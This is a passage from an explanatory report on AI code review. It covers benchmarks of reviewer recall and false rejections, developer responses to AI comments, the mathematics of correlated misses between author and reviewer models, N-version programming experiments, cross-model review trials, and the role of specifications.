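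An edit is also weak evidence that a comment was right, since a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion to save time. These percentages also don't measure how many faults were in the 64% of AI-written changes that drew no comment. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need a bug fix later, which is a more relevant measure, but they give no figure. They also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

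### Rejecting correct code

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject code that works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five language models on more than 700 short programming tasks. For each task, the models judged one correct and one faulty solution against a written description, without running either. Jin and Chen used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a proposed fix as well.

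This table shows the share of correct solutions the models rejected on HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python tasks. The share of faulty solutions they accepted is in brackets.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% (2.4%) | 58.5% (0%) | 73.2% (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% (2.4%) | 34.1% (1.2%) | 36.0% (0.6%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% (8.5%) | 23.2% (7.3%) | 34.1% (5.5%) |
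| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% (6.7%) | 31.1% (14.6%) | 48.8% (4.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% (17.1%) | 86.6% (6.7%) | 84.1% (6.1%) |

Every model rejected more correct code under the longest prompt than under the shortest. The effect of asking for an explanation varied, and two models made slightly fewer wrong rejections with it. The models caught more faults with the longer prompts, but also made many more wrong rejections. On another set of tasks, MBPP, GPT-4o made 184 wrong rejections under the shortest prompt and 451 under the longest, while its wrong acceptances fell from 19 to nearly none. That is about 14 extra wrong rejections for each additional faulty program caught, which is worthwhile only if missing a fault does more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

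Half of the solutions in the experiment were faulty, so the reviewers' rejections were right more often than they would be if faults were rarer. If only 100 of 1,000 functions were faulty, a reviewer with the error rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the shortest prompt would reject about 98 of the faulty functions and 236 of the 900 correct ones, so only 29% of its rejections would be right.

When the models explained a wrong rejection, they claimed a logic error 48% of the time, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14% of cases, they cited a requirement that wasn't in the description. For example, a reviewer might reject a correct calculator because it doesn't handle dates typed as text.

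Running the model's proposed fix removed many of these wrong rejections. Jin and Chen tested the original program and the repaired version on the same inputs. They changed the verdict to an approval if both passed and gave the same answers, since the repair was then unnecessary, or if only the original passed. If only the repair passed, the rejection stood. On HumanEval, this cut the average rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, but the share of faulty solutions it accepted rose from zero to 1.8%.

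The method relies partly on tests that came with the tasks, so somebody must already know some of the right answers. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they judged single functions without a repository or any way to run code. The experiment shows how a reviewer can go wrong when it has only its own reasoning, but it doesn't give an error rate for current products.

### How many known faults reviewers find

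Researchers usually measure recall by collecting old code changes whose faults were later identified and checking whether a reviewer reports those faults. The results vary widely with the model, the kind of fault and what counts as finding it.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for substantive improvements in 500 of them. The other 500 had no known issues, so any comment on them counted as a false alarm. With the best review tool tested, GPT-5 found 36% of the issues, but only 15% of its comments matched one, for an F1 score of 21%. It found 65% of the issues that affected what the program did.

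The measured precision is low partly because Zeng and colleagues counted a report as a false alarm even if it described a real fault that the human reviewers had overlooked. But they also read 100 of the false alarms about the program's behaviour from a tool running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most reflected a real weakness in the tool. In 48%, the tool had misunderstood the surrounding code, as when it warned that a value might have the wrong type although the same change had just set the type. In another 17%, it treated any large edit as risky, and 16% were too vague to act on.

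When Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each change ten times and combined its reports, its recall rose from 14% to 30% and its F1 score from 15% to 22%. A single review therefore misses much that the same model can find. Most of the F1 gain came within the first five reviews.

Later benchmarks concentrate on confirmed faults. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 faults in Python projects to the changes that introduced them. The best systems they tested, running GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the faults. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. Because 78% of its comments were useful, its users would have had no sign of how much it was missing. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide on their own what to merge.

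Newer models do much better. Yang, He and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, gathered 1,000 faults from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the faults before the change was merged and missed the other half, which were found only later. An AI reviewer got credit for a fault if it was among the reviewer's first five findings.

| Model | Caught before merging | Found after merging | Average cost per review |
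|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |

Average recall across both groups rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5. The two models came out about five months apart in 2026. The faults found after merging are a better test of what an AI reviewer adds, because human review had already failed to stop them. Opus 5 would have caught nearly two-thirds of these faults, and each review would have cost about $3 and taken about ten minutes.

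GPT-5 mini found similar shares of the faults discovered after merging in the two benchmarks, even though the benchmarks' best results were about 33% and 72%. Pereira and colleagues took their faults from problems that users reported after merging, and the model found 33.7% of them. In the larger benchmark, it found 33.4% of the faults discovered after merging. The two groups set up the model differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that better models account for much of the gap between the best results.

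Opus 5's results on open-source code may not carry over to a company's private code. Yang, He and colleagues also tested four leading models on 800 faults from two very large private repositories, and performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Reviewers are much better at finding faults that are visible in the changed lines. These made up 46% of the open-source faults but only 23% of the private ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. This difference explained only about a fifth of the drop. Another possible cause is that the models saw the open-source projects, and perhaps the later fixes, in training.

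AI reviewers were also less likely to find a fault in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. The same is true of human reviewers, so splitting up a large change should help both.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into nine major projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four, with no statistically significant difference between them. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws.

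To get credit, a reviewer had to explain the cause of the flaw. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in the right file but blamed the wrong mechanism. In Wasmtime, a program that runs code in isolation, one function had switched to a different kind of table index, but another part of the program still passed it the old kind. A general warning about going past the end of the table earned no credit, because a programmer who followed it would have added a check and left the flaw in place. A benchmark that only required reviewers to flag the right file would have counted many of these misses as successes.

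Specialized security tools didn't reliably improve results. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points compared with the same model in the ordinary Codex program, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security tool raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports to read.

The progress in recall is well documented, but neither of these late-2026 studies measures precision, so the number of false alarms is unclear. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, at most one of which could match the known fault, and nobody checked how many of the others were real.

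### What developers do with the comments

Developers' reactions give a rough idea of precision in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received replies in 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed another 7.3% with colleagues, and rejected 56.3%.

Many rejected comments were technically valid. In 42% of the rejections, the developer had chosen the criticised solution on purpose or preferred it. One developer, for example, had left out error handling because the program was a prototype. In another 43%, the reported problem did not exist. These false alarms made up about 24% of all comments with replies. The remaining rejected suggestions were redundant or unrelated to the purpose of the change.

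These figures leave out more than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments in those projects, because nobody replied to them. Some developers may have fixed the code without replying, and others may have ignored the comment. The data also end in September 2025, before most of the models in the newer benchmarks came out. The share of accepted comments had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

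*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that code changes followed more often when a person reviewed human-written code than when an AI agent took part in the review. Human reviewers may write better comments, but developers may also feel more obliged to respond to a colleague than to a program.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million changes in 207 projects that had moved from human review to AI agents. In many of these projects, teams reached decisions faster when an agent started the review or several agents took part. But the quality of the review process did not improve, and by most comparisons it was worse than with human reviewers alone.

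However, Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines, rather than counting faults. One sign was that the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's changes, which is always true of an AI reviewer that comments on everything. Teams also tended to use agents on larger changes. The results are a reason to doubt that AI review improved these projects' review habits, but they don't show that more faults got through.

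In most AI reviews of AI-written code on GitHub, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 AI-written changes that an AI had reviewed. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases (84%). A different product reviewed 45,269 changes, and some changes had both kinds of review. A product can run on more than one model, and two products can use the same model, so these numbers don't measure how often a model reviewed its own work.

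## Whether a second AI misses the same faults as the first

When an AI reviews an AI-written change on GitHub, both AIs usually belong to the same product. If they also share a model, both may misnumber Python's weekdays, and the reviewer will then miss the calculator's Saturday fault. A different model may get the numbering right, or it may have learned the same error from the same public code. Two systems have correlated failures if they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A second AI catches fewer of the faults the first one missed when this correlation is stronger.

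### How the misses of two reviewers combine

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults (0.3 × 0.3) would get past both. In practice the figure is usually higher, because some faults are harder to see than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics for programs that separate teams write from one specification. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to people and tools that look for faults.

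Let *θ* be the probability that a reviewer misses a given fault. It is low for an obvious slip and high for a subtle one. If two reviewers have the same *θ* for every fault and work separately, both miss a given fault with probability *θ*². Over all faults, the average probability that both miss is

mean(*θ*²) = (mean *θ*)² + Var(*θ*)

where Var(*θ*), the variance, measures how much *θ* differs from one fault to the next. A variance is never negative, so these two reviewers can't do better than 9%. They reach 9% only if all faults are equally hard to find.

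For example, suppose each reviewer misses an easy fault with probability 0.1 and a hard fault with probability 0.5, and half of the faults are easy. The mean is still 0.3. About 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones get past both reviewers, which averages 13%. The formula gives the same result, 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Out of 1,000 faults, 130 get past both reviewers instead of 90. Once the first reviewer has missed a fault, the second misses it with probability 0.13/0.3, or about 43%, because a fault that the first reviewer missed is probably a hard one.

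The gap widens with more reviewers. Five of these reviewers would together miss 1.6% of the faults, more than six times the 0.24% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. If the model always misses a certain kind of fault, *θ* is 1 for that kind, and repeating the review will not find it.

AI reviewers miss the same faults far more often than chance would predict. In the security benchmark by Yang, Yang and colleagues, all eight models missed the same 23 of 265 flaws. Given how many flaws each model found, if their misses had been unrelated, all eight would have missed fewer than one of the same flaws on average.

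Two reviewers may also find different faults hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that deliberately use different methods. For two reviewers A and B, the probability that both miss becomes

mean(*θ*_A × *θ*_B) = mean *θ*_A × mean *θ*_B + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose A misses each fault in the first half with probability 0.1 and each fault in the second half with probability 0.5, while B does the reverse. Each misses 30% of the faults overall, but both miss the same fault with probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Using deliberately different methods can therefore reduce the share of faults that both miss to below the 9% expected if their misses were unrelated.

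An experiment on railway signalling software showed this effect in people. Littlewood and colleagues used its results for 27 students who looked for faults by reading code and 36 who ran tests. Each student examined two programs with eight seeded faults apiece. In the second program, one fault escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers, while another escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues estimated how many faults different pairs would miss:

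| Pair of students | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair missed the fewest faults in both programs, but it missed fewer than would be expected if the two reviews' misses were unrelated only in the second program. Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two reviews by method A would work as well as two by method B, one review by each works better, provided the methods really differ. If A is much stronger than B, using A twice may be better. Anyone choosing a second AI reviewer must likewise weigh how much it differs from the first against how good it is.

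The formulas also apply to an author and a reviewer, except that the reviewer's average miss rate must give more weight to the faults the author makes more often. Suppose an AI author mishandles weekends in 10% of its functions and holidays in 2%. Reviewer A misses 60% of weekend faults and 20% of holiday faults, and reviewer B misses 20% and 60%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds, each reviewer misses 40%, but on this author's code A misses 53% and B misses 27%. A reviewer that runs on the author's model could easily be like A, missing more of the faults the author makes most often, and its benchmark score would not show this.

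### Separate authors, shared mistakes

The best-known evidence that separate authors make the same mistakes comes from a 1986 experiment on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the versions vote on each output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a simplified missile-defence program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. All 27 programs passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

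Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave a wrong answer on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, some students tested only whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

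Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI authors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. The expected number would be 115.36 if the programs failed independently.

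The most common shared mistake was in geometry. Several conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of these conditions, many programs calculated the radius of the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees, they also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the triangle's longest side. A program with this fault can report that the points don't fit when they do. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several competing tools. An ambiguity in the specification explained a smaller group of failures.

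Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in every possible group of three, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting helped them much less. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Voting removes a mistake that only one member makes, but two members that use the wrong circle will outvote a third that uses the right one.

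The two experiments show that different people, or different models, can write the same fault. Neither tested whether they would miss that fault when reviewing someone else's code. A model that used the wrong circle in its own program might notice the error as a reviewer, especially if it could run the program on three points that lie almost in a line. Still, the shared mistakes are a reason to suspect that reviewers miss the same faults.

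### How much it helps to mix models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models each solve a larger set of 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On average, 66% of program pairs failed the same further tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, this rose to 72%.

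Voting helped only a little. Nogueira and colleagues counted a program, or a group of programs, as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. To separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the programs, they calculated how much voting would have helped if the failures had been independent, and what share of that gain the groups achieved:

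| Group of programs | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one programming language | 37% | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model therefore helped most, while changing the prompt, for instance to ask for an unconventional solution, made little difference. If reviewers behave the same way, a company will gain much less independence by telling the model that wrote the code to act as a strict outside examiner than by using a different model for the review.

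Even pairing different models had limits. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. Programs with different test results could also have the same underlying fault. On one problem about the layout of numbers in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the numbers were arranged.

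In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail on the same input. This is closer to review, where a fault gets through only if the author makes it and the reviewer misses it. They generated programs for three problems with 14 models and compared them with about 19,000 human-written programs from before AI coding became common.

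For each kind of pair, they divided the average failure rate of a single program by the failure rate of the pair. If failures were independent, a pair of programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail once in 100 million, a 10,000-fold improvement. To compare pools of equal quality, they removed the least reliable programs from each pool until it reached a chosen failure rate. The table gives their results for two of the problems, which were to find the longest chain in a number sequence and to check whether a factorial is divisible by a given number.

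| Problem | Average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequence | 1 in 10,000 | 168 times better | 3,345 times | 6,342 times | 10,000 times |
| Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 212 times better | 119 times | 407 times | 100,000 times |

In both rows, the mixed pair did better than two human programs or two AI programs, but not as well as it would have if the programs had failed independently. In some other groups of programs for the number sequence, mixed pairs did better than independence would predict, which means that people and models tended to fail on different inputs. Almeida and colleagues caution that estimates at very low failure rates can depend on a single remaining fault. The results support keeping some human checking, since people seem to make partly different mistakes from AI,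 but they don't show that a person reading the code would notice the AI's mistakes.

Models also share errors outside programming. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) that tested more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

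For code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because those models avoided the simple errors that weaker ones shared. Their twelve models did not include the largest systems, and choosing the same wrong option on a questionnaire differs from failing the same software test, so it remains unclear whether the mistakes of today's leading models are becoming more alike. If they are, buying a reviewer from another company will provide less independence than a buyer might expect.

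### Claude and Codex review each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested review directly. They are university researchers, and neither company whose model they tested ran the experiment. They compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex program. Each model wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard contest problems dating from after its training data ended, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's.

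The reviewer received the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

| Author | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
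| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |

Claude's review raised the success rate of Codex's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%, while Codex's review lowered that of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%. Both changes were statistically significant, but when Xiang and colleagues compared the two mixed pairs directly, the difference between 89.7% and 82.8% was not. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that having Codex write and Claude review works better than the reverse.

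The repair counts are better evidence of whether the models miss the same faults. Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can find many of its own faults when asked to look again. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failures. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore helped modestly with Codex's failures and made no difference to the count for Claude's, though ten failures are too few to settle much. Not all of the failures were errors of logic. In one case, Claude only had to remove formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading the program.

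The reviewers differed more in how much working code they broke. Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct drafts. In one, it replaced a correct method for finding the median of a moving set of numbers with an entirely new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues had the impression from the cases they read that Codex tended to start again when unsure, while Claude made small repairs, but they didn't count how often each did so. The instructions may have encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer had to output a whole program even when it found nothing wrong. A reviewer that only reports faults can't break code directly, but a programmer may still break it by acting on a false alarm.

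Claude was also the better programmer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from that of a stronger one. Claude without review solved as many problems as the best pair, Claude reviewing its own code, and cost 58% as much. It also solved two more problems than Codex did with Claude's review, at about half the cost. On these problems, the best use of the money was to have the stronger model write the code without review.

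That conclusion may not hold for third-party review, which also has to tell users whether to trust existing code. A developer may have good reasons for using a particular AI author, and the software's users still need someone to check the code. The tasks were also self-contained contest problems. A reviewer that could run code or look through a large project might have fixed more faults and broken fewer working programs.

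### A fresh session or a different model

Song distinguishes four ways in which an AI reviewer can be independent of the author:

- Context independence means that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which the author produced the work.
- Temporal independence means that it reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- Structural independence means that it isn't subordinate to the author, so it has less reason to defer to the author's conclusions.
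- Model independence means that it is a different model, usually from another company.

These categories mostly fall under technical independence in the IEEE's definition, and none of them covers management or money.

The evidence that context independence helps comes mainly from repeated reviews. In the earlier experiment with 30 pieces of work and 150 seeded faults, a second review in the original session had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a fresh session. The second review added more false alarms than real findings, which lowered precision from 26.2% for a single review in that session to 21.0%. But a single review in the original session had an F1 score of 27.1%, and Song found no significant difference between that score and the fresh session's. Starting a fresh session takes little effort, but these results don't show that it works better than a single self-review.

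There are other reasons to keep the author's conversation from the reviewer. Song cites Tsui (2026), who tested 14 openly available models and found that they often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that appeared to come from outside. A long conversation also contains the author's assumptions and justifications, which the reviewer may accept. Song's experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

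To test whether a different model would review better, Song had three models from other companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash) review the same 30 pieces of work, all by Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison covered 900 sessions, including the earlier reviews. In a single review, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3%, not significantly different from the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so switching to a weaker model did not help.

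One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 faults (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, they found 76 of 145 faults and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using two different models.

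Of the 150 faults, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54. The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula was therefore positive, meaning that the two models tended to miss the same faults. Their findings still overlapped less than those of two sessions of the same model. On average, two fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of their combined findings, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this difference could be because the models found different numbers of faults.

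The figure of 56.7% needs some caution. It comes from the first of three runs. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the faults, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code; the rest were technical tutorials and presentation scripts. A fresh Claude review had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 on the code (40.7% against 37.2%), but GPT-5.4 scored much higher on the tutorials. Song gives no separate result for pairs of reviews on code alone.

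The scoring was also rough. A program matched each report to a planted fault by line number and keywords, and a report with the right line number could count as a match even if its explanation was wrong. Nobody checked the matches by hand. The descriptions of the faults were in Korean, but in the first run 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have scored Claude too low. Song, who did the study alone, excluded 14 failed sessions and one run of self-reviews. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they might not have been the model's own output.

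A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps or biases in what it has learned. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to this cause. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist. This could happen whenever a newer AI author uses a function released after the reviewer was trained. A reviewer that can run the code or read current documentation could check that the function exists before reporting a fault.

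In Song's experiment, hiding the original request from the reviewer, as well as the conversation, left GPT-5.4's F1 score almost unchanged at 32.1%. The two Gemini models' scores rose by two or three points, but Song did not test whether chance could explain those gains. The planted faults included wrong facts and internal contradictions, which a reviewer can often find without knowing what the user asked for. A reviewer does need the request to find other faults, such as a calculator that counts Saturdays against the client's wishes.

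## What the reviewer checks the code against

An AI reviewer that receives the business-day calculator without the client's request can see that the code counts Saturdays, but not whether it should. Business days run from Monday to Friday for the Korean office, as most readers would guess, but the American rescission rule also counts Saturdays, and the working week for a company in Saudi Arabia runs from Sunday to Thursday. For 7 to 13 December 2026, the Korean calendar gives five business days, the rescission rule gives six, and the Saudi calendar gives five, with Sunday in place of Friday. The reviewer needs a stated calendar to know which answer is correct, because nothing in Python or the program settles it.

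### The charge of circularity

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that AI review without a specification is circular. The reviewer infers what the program should do from what it does, then checks the program against that inference. If the calculator counts Saturdays, the reviewer may conclude that the client wanted Saturdays counted. A reviewer from another company is less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, but it has no more information about what the client wanted.

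The argument applies only if the reviewer lacks the instructions for the code. An AI author normally starts from someone's instructions, so the simplest fix is to give the reviewer those too.

Zietsman ran three small experiments, each on five Python functions with one planted fault per function. An AI reviewer examined each function five times without a specification. For comparison, an automatic tool ran scenarios, which are tests in near-English such as "given a week without holidays, when I count its business days, then I get five".

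The first experiment used textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Claude found the error in all 25 reviews, even though it had also written the code. The second used code that was wrong only under the conventions of a particular trade. Its first run was spoiled because comments in the code stated those conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification. With neutral comments, Claude found three of the faults every time and a fourth, in a calculation of company shares, four times out of five. In all five reviews, it missed that a function for estimating interest rates used the wrong method for the bond market. Each time, it raised a concern about the order of the data instead and declared the function correct.

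The third experiment used four reviewers. The table shows how many times out of five each one found the fault.

| Planted fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cause of an injury accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
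| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all five reviews, Claude wrongly asserted that the swapped fuel reserve values were the international rule. None of the models applied the medical coding rule that an external cause, such as a fall, cannot be the main diagnosis.

The scenarios caught every fault in all three experiments, but this was almost guaranteed because whoever wrote them already knew where the faults were. The third experiment included 100 reviews, but the repetitions added almost no evidence because in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and function, the model found the fault either every time or never. Five hand-picked functions can't give a general detection rate, and two of the four reviewers ran on Anthropic models. Small clues also affected detection. Amazon Q had found the gas fault five times out of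 five until Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it.

The experiments show that a reviewer can fill in a missing specification from memory if the convention is well known, and that its memory is sometimes wrong. Memory would not help with a company's unpublished rule, and Zietsman points out that no public experiment can test that case.

None of the experiments deliberately compared the same reviewer with and without a specification. Zietsman cites an industrial trial by Wang and colleagues (2025) that came closer. When specifications written by people guided the AI reviewer, developers' adoption of its suggestions was 90.9% higher than with an ordinary AI reviewer. This suggests that the comments became more relevant, but it doesn't show that the reviewer found more faults.

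### Faults that need no specification

Some behaviour is wrong whatever the client wanted. Hardly anyone wants a program to crash on an empty list, let a stranger read another user's files or write past the end of its memory. A reviewer checks for these faults against the rules of the programming language and ordinary expectations about security, which the client doesn't need to state.

Contradictions within a program are another kind of evidence. If the calculator treats Saturday as a working day but the reminder system that calls it does not, at least one of them is probably wrong. The reviewer can report the conflict but can't tell which component to fix.

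Subtler faults may also leave traces in the code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the unwritten rules of a program's design, often without causing a crash or any other failure that automatic tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Anthropic was testing a use for the kind of product it sells, but the benchmarks described earlier also suggest that language models can find such faults. Claude Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the faults that human reviewers had missed, without being given a full specification.

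The charge of circularity therefore doesn't apply to all AI review. Zietsman would confine AI reviewers mainly to structure, such as a half-finished move from one design to another, and leave behaviour to specifications and automatic tests. AI reviewers would then miss many real faults that they can find. The charge does hold for faults like the Saturday one, where the code is sensible under one calendar and wrong under another.

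### What each reference settles

A reviewer can check code against several kinds of reference. The plain-language request covers nearly every date range, but it can be vague. The other references in this table give exact answers, for anywhere from a handful of ranges (examples) to every range (a formal specification).

| Reference | For the calculator | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
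| Request in plain words | "Count Monday to Friday, except Korean public holidays" | Whatever the client thought to mention | Vague points, such as whether both end dates count |
| Examples and tests | 7 to 13 December 2026 gives 5 | The answer for those dates | Every other range |
| Simple, slow program | Count the days in a printed list of working days | The answer for any range that somebody runs | Ranges that nobody runs |
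| Formal specification | A formula with a set of holidays | The answer for every range | Whether the formula and the holidays are the right ones |

An example can rule out one fault and still leave the requirement ambiguous. "7 to 13 December gives 5" rules out the Saturday fault but fits both the Korean and the Saudi calendar. A second example, covering only 12 and 13 December, would distinguish them, because the answer is zero under the Korean calendar and one under the Saudi.

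Besides checking individual answers, the simple program can serve as the specification. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* proposes that a person and an AI write it together. The AI would then write a fast version and prove that the two always agree, including on input ranges that nobody tests.

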